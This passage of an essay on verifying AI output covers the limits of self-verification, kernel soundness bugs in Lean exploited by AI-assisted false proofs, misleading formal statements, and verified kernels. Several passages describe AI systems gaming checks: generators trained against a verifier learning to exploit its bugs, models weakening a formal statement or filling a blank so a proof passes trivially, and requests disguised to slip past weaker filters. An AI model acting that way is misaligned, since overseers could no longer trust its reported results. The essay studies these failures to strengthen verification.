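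In *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, Young (2025) proves that determining whether a set of ambiguous rules has a consistent interpretation is NP-complete. For example, "helpful" might mean doing what users ask or serving their best interests, and either reading might conflict with some reading of "protect privacy". This is the satisfiability problem, with a choice of two meanings in place of true and false. Young infers that a system that answers a complex question of this kind quickly can't have verified its interpretation completely. But NP-completeness describes the worst case, and ordinary cases can be far easier, so the inference holds only when the particular rules are hard to reconcile. Twenty ambiguous terms with two meanings each have about a million combinations, which a laptop can check quickly.

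Cryptographers have proved a related limit for filters weaker than the model they screen. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can disguise a harmful request so that the model can decode it but the filter can't.

The theorems based on self-reference don't show how often a verifier will fail in ordinary use. Panigrahy and Sharan's G and Moser and colleagues' q each defeat one particular verifier, and a developer is unlikely to come across either by accident. The risk is greater if a generator trains against a gate for long enough to predict its decisions. The drifting benchmark score and Wang's two worlds require only a time limit that hides slow successes or a set of questions without known answers, both of which are common in AI development. The generator doesn't have to model its verifier in these cases.

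## 2026: proof checkers put under pressure by AI

A program that checks formal proofs avoids most of these impossibility theorems because it only has to decide whether a given proof follows the rules, not whether a statement is true. In 2026 AI models produced far more proofs for these programs to check than people ever had, and researchers also used AI models to search the programs for flaws.

### An untrusted prover and a small kernel

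A *proof assistant* is a program for writing formal proofs. Most of its code helps people or AI models find a proof, and this code can be complicated and full of mistakes. A small part called the *kernel* checks every step. If the kernel is correct, it doesn't matter how the rest of the program, or an AI model using it, came up with the proof.

The design goes back to LCF, a proof assistant that the computer scientist Robin Milner described in 1972. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) explains the safeguard in the later version of LCF, for which Milner designed the programming language ML. "Theorem" is a special type of data, and only the kernel's functions, which carry out the rules of inference, can create data of this type. For example, one function takes the theorems "A" and "if A, then B" and returns the theorem "B". Other code can call these functions in any order but cannot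 make a theorem any other way.

With this safeguard, the program doesn't need to store the proof. Lean, the proof assistant used for most of the AI mathematics of 2026, stores it anyway as a *proof term* that records every step. The proof term is a certificate, so anyone can export it and check it again on another computer with a different kernel.

### Checking AI mathematics

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 mathematical problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computation as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, as Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports. (Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* gives about a third. OpenAI had promised to add more code over time, which may explain the difference.)

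The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others, and the mathematician Alex Townsend told Retraction Watch that he expected more errors to turn up.

None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code. A kernel would normally catch a wrong sign, because the next line of the proof wouldn't follow. But all three failed because of a single error, so they are weak evidence about how much more reliable the manuscripts with code are.

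The largest projects formalised mathematics that people had already proved. In September Anthropic announced a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the last item on a 20-year-old list of 100 formalisation challenges, according to Xena Project's *FLT* (2026). A group of AI agents wrote its 13 million lines in 11 days. By November Anthropic could do the same work in 30 hours. The startup Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof tens of thousands of pages long. Quanta Magazine reports that Axiom found 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers while doing so.

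Checking a proof of this size is simple, but it can take a lot of computing resources. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who runs the Xena Project, ran out of memory when he tried to compile Anthropic's proof on his own machine. He succeeded after Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### False proofs that kernels accepted

A flaw in a kernel can be serious even if it affects very few proofs, since every statement follows from a single contradiction.

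Such flaws have occurred before. Paulson mentions several in Rocq, another proof assistant, that came from the way its kernel handled recursive functions. In July 2026 Lean's developers had to fix two soundness bugs within a week.

Patrick Hulin found the first bug with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) explains that only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, and that such a program already had simpler ways to cheat. The bug didn't affect people who checked untrusted proofs with the recommended tool, *comparator*, which runs the untrusted code in isolation, exports the finished proof, and checks that it proves the statement the user asked for.

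The second bug did affect them. It came to light through the Collatz conjecture, which says that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, and tripled and increased by 1 when odd. On 25 July Ramana Kumar, a specialist in verified software, published a Lean "disproof" that he had produced with AI assistance.

*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's chief architect (de Moura, 2026), traces the false proof to a missing check in how the kernel handled certain complicated data type definitions. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the false proof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug on 28 July. The developers had a fix within an hour. The error was in the program that applied Lean's rules, not in the rules themselves.

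Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then searched the kernel with an AI model specialised in cybersecurity and found more programming mistakes, some of which made the kernel unsound. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists the repairs made by August. In September, Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) reported three more ways to prove a contradiction, which Selsam had found with OpenAI's internal models. Two came from bugs in the kernel and one from a bug in the software that manages its memory. The developers fixed all three and added further checks.

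All three bugs required a deliberately constructed input. An ordinary mathematical mistake is very unlikely to produce one, so a kernel with such a bug still catches almost every honest error. But a generator that exploits the bug can get any false statement accepted. The share of wrong answers that a verifier accepts therefore depends on whether the generator is trying to fool it, even when the verifier only applies fixed rules.

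AI developers may create such generators unintentionally, because they train models by rewarding them for proofs that Lean accepts. Max and Thomas, who wrote *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, have bet $256 on whether a flawed AI-generated proof will mislead experts. Max wins if, within a year, someone posts one that passes comparator, and experienced Lean programmers who examine it take at least 48 hours to find the flaw.

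Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean code professionally, expects more bugs but doubts that a false proof would survive that long. An exported proof is an inert file, so experts can examine it in many ways without running the code that produced it. The Collatz "disproof" supports his view so far, since Max concedes that any reviewer could see the cheat. However, it was a demonstration, so its author had little reason to hide the cheat.

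### What a second kernel adds

Kumar's false proof also passed nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language. Nanoda did not have the official kernel's bug, but the proof also exploited an unrelated bug in nanoda. Jeremy Chen had already reported that bug, and newer versions of nanoda no longer had it. De Moura concludes that independent checking still works, provided users keep both kernels up to date. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

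Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, was less impressed. He wrote on 30 July that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had found a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He compared storing proofs for independent checking to towing a spare car that breaks down along with the first.

Two days later de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the additional mistakes Selsam had found by then. This only partly answers Paulson, because Selsam was looking for bugs and nobody had been relying on a false proof. In September nanoda also accepted a false proof based on one of the three new bugs.

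A second kernel helps most when it doesn't share the first one's mistakes, and the same is true of a second AI model. Lean4lean, a kernel that Mario Carneiro wrote in Lean, had the same bug as the official kernel in July because Carneiro had copied that part of the design.

Paulson also criticizes Lean's kernel for doing too much. People often define a type of data by how to build it. For example, a list is either empty or an item followed by a list. In Isabelle and the proof assistant HOL Light, code outside the kernel derives such definitions from a few simple axioms, so a mistake in that code can't produce a contradiction. Lean's kernel handles these definitions directly, and that part of it failed in July. Paulson recommends HOL Light or the related HOL4 to anyone whose main concern is soundness, though he admits that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

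Since October Lean has come with four additional kernels, and a single command checks a project with all of them.

### Does the formal statement mean what was intended?

Even a perfect kernel establishes only that a proof is valid for the statement in the code. Buzzard illustrates the problem with a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

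This is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No sound kernel will accept a proof of it, so people would soon notice the mistake. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. If the code required a, b and c to be positive but allowed only values of n that are multiples of 4, the statement would follow from the case n = 4, which Fermat proved himself. Every kernel would rightly accept the proof, even though it wouldn't be a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

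The code may also prove less than the paper it accompanies. Xena Project found that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered more. Similarly, in December OpenAI posted six papers that claim to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The papers claim infinitely many counterexamples, but according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), the proof that Lean reportedly accepted covers only one.

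Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* tested 26 Lean files that its own website had described as machine-checked. Six kernels accepted all 26, but 13 statements on the website claimed more than the files proved. Adding a seventh kernel would not have revealed any of these overstatements.

People can usually check whether a short formal statement matches the intended one, but this is harder when the statement relies on new definitions. The statement of Axiom's theorem about finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who had checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's code proves the theorem. A random mistake in a definition would probably have made the theorem false and so impossible to prove. But this argument doesn't cover mistakes that make the theorem easier to prove,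 which an AI model might be more likely to make when it has to produce a proof.

Comparator avoids some, but not all, of these problems by having the user write the statement. Suppose a model must fill in a blank with "true" or "false" and prove that its answer is equivalent to the Collatz conjecture. It could instead fill in the blank with the conjecture itself and prove the equivalence in one line. The instructions for comparator on Reservoir, Lean's package index, therefore require an additional verifier, possibly a human, for all challenges with such blanks.

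Verified software has the same weakness. kirancodes.me's *Who watches the watchers* examines lean-zip, a data compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. The post reports two bugs, both outside the proved code. One was in a part whose behaviour nobody had specified, and the other in the software that runs compiled Lean programs.

### Who verifies the verifier?

That second bug shows how a kernel depends on other software. The kernel needs a compiler to translate its source code into machine code. Lean's developers also had to require a newer version of GMP, a library for calculating with large numbers, because bugs in older versions could make Lean unsound in rare cases.

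Ken Thompson showed in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* that reading a program's source code can't rule out faults in the compiled program. Programmers usually compile a new version of a compiler with the old version. Thompson described a compiler with two hidden additions, which inserted a back door whenever it compiled the program that checks passwords, and inserted both additions again whenever it compiled a new version of itself. The programmer could then delete the additions from the compiler's source code, and every later version would still contain them. The same trick could make a proof checker's compiled kernel accept a false proof.

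One defence, which David A. Wheeler developed later, uses a second compiler obtained elsewhere. The second compiler compiles the suspect compiler's source code, and the resulting compiler then compiles the same source code. If the suspect compiler doesn't contain the trick and always gives the same output for the same input, the final machine code should match, bit for bit, what the suspect compiler produces from its own source code. The regress stops at the assumption that the second compiler doesn't contain the same trick.

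An ordinary compiler bug can also produce a false proof. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a mismatch between Lean's logical definition of a text operation and the compiled version. The security company calculated the same result both ways and obtained a contradiction, which it used to write a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel was not at fault, because the proof used an option that accepts compiled results without checking them. Lean's list of the proof's axioms showed that the option had been used.

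Kumar, who later published the Collatz "disproof", addressed the compiler problem in his 2016 dissertation, *Self-compilation and self-verification*. It presents a compiler for CakeML, a version of ML, and a proof that the machine code the compiler produces behaves as the source code requires. Kumar ran the compiler on its own source code inside the proof assistant HOL4, so every step of the translation was part of a formal proof. This gave him machine code that no unverified compiler had produced, with a theorem about its behaviour. He then applied the method to a kernel for higher-order logic, the theory that HOL4 uses.

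Kumar's proof still relies on HOL4's kernel, which checked it, and on a mathematical description of the processor. It also needs an assumption about sets that is stronger than anything higher-order logic can prove, because a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Kumar later co-wrote Candle, a verified version of HOL Light, which his company uses.

Lean has followed a similar path. In August, lean4lean's proof of correctness didn't yet cover the kind of definition that caused the July bug. De Moura thought a finished proof would have exposed the bug, since nobody can prove a faulty check correct.

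Another verified kernel, con-leche, was ready first. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote con-leche and proved it consistent under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts holds in a mathematical structure built from sets, so con-leche can't accept a contradiction if the underlying set theory is consistent. Con-leche is also fast enough for everyday use. It checks the 2.5 million lines of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, in about 100 seconds.

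Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so nobody has to trust Claude's judgement. That kernel had several soundness bugs in 2026, but a false proof would have had to exploit one, and users can recheck the proof with other kernels. People still have to confirm that the theorem states the right property and accept the consistency of the set theory without a proof.

A bug in Lean's compiler could also make con-leche give wrong results. To guard against this, Breitner used AI to translate it into another programming language, Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. A compiler bug could then let a wrong proof past both kernels only if two very different compilers had matching bugs. This resembles Wheeler's defence against Thompson's trick.

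All these kernels stay fixed while they check a proof. In 2026, Amin built a system that can change its own rules. It has several levels, and each level determines how the one below it runs. A *gate* between two levels lets a change through only if it comes with a proof that the change satisfies a stated policy. This policy belongs to the level above, so the system can change it too, but only through the next gate up.

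In Amin's example, the policy is that everything that already worked must keep its result. At first, the expression (2 3 4) has no meaning, because 2 is not an operation. A proposed change makes it mean 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. The change comes with a Lean proof that existing results such as 1 + 2 = 3 stay the same, so the gate accepts it. The gate rejects a second change, which would double every numerical result. It would turn 1 + 2 into 6, so no valid proof exists.

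The gates check one proof at a time, so no level has to prove that its own reasoning is sound. But each policy gets its authority only from the level above it, so somebody has to choose the policy at the highest level in use without a gate to check it. All the gates also rely on Lean to check proofs. If its kernel accepted a contradiction, as it did in July, a proposer who knew how to exploit the bug could get any change through at every level.
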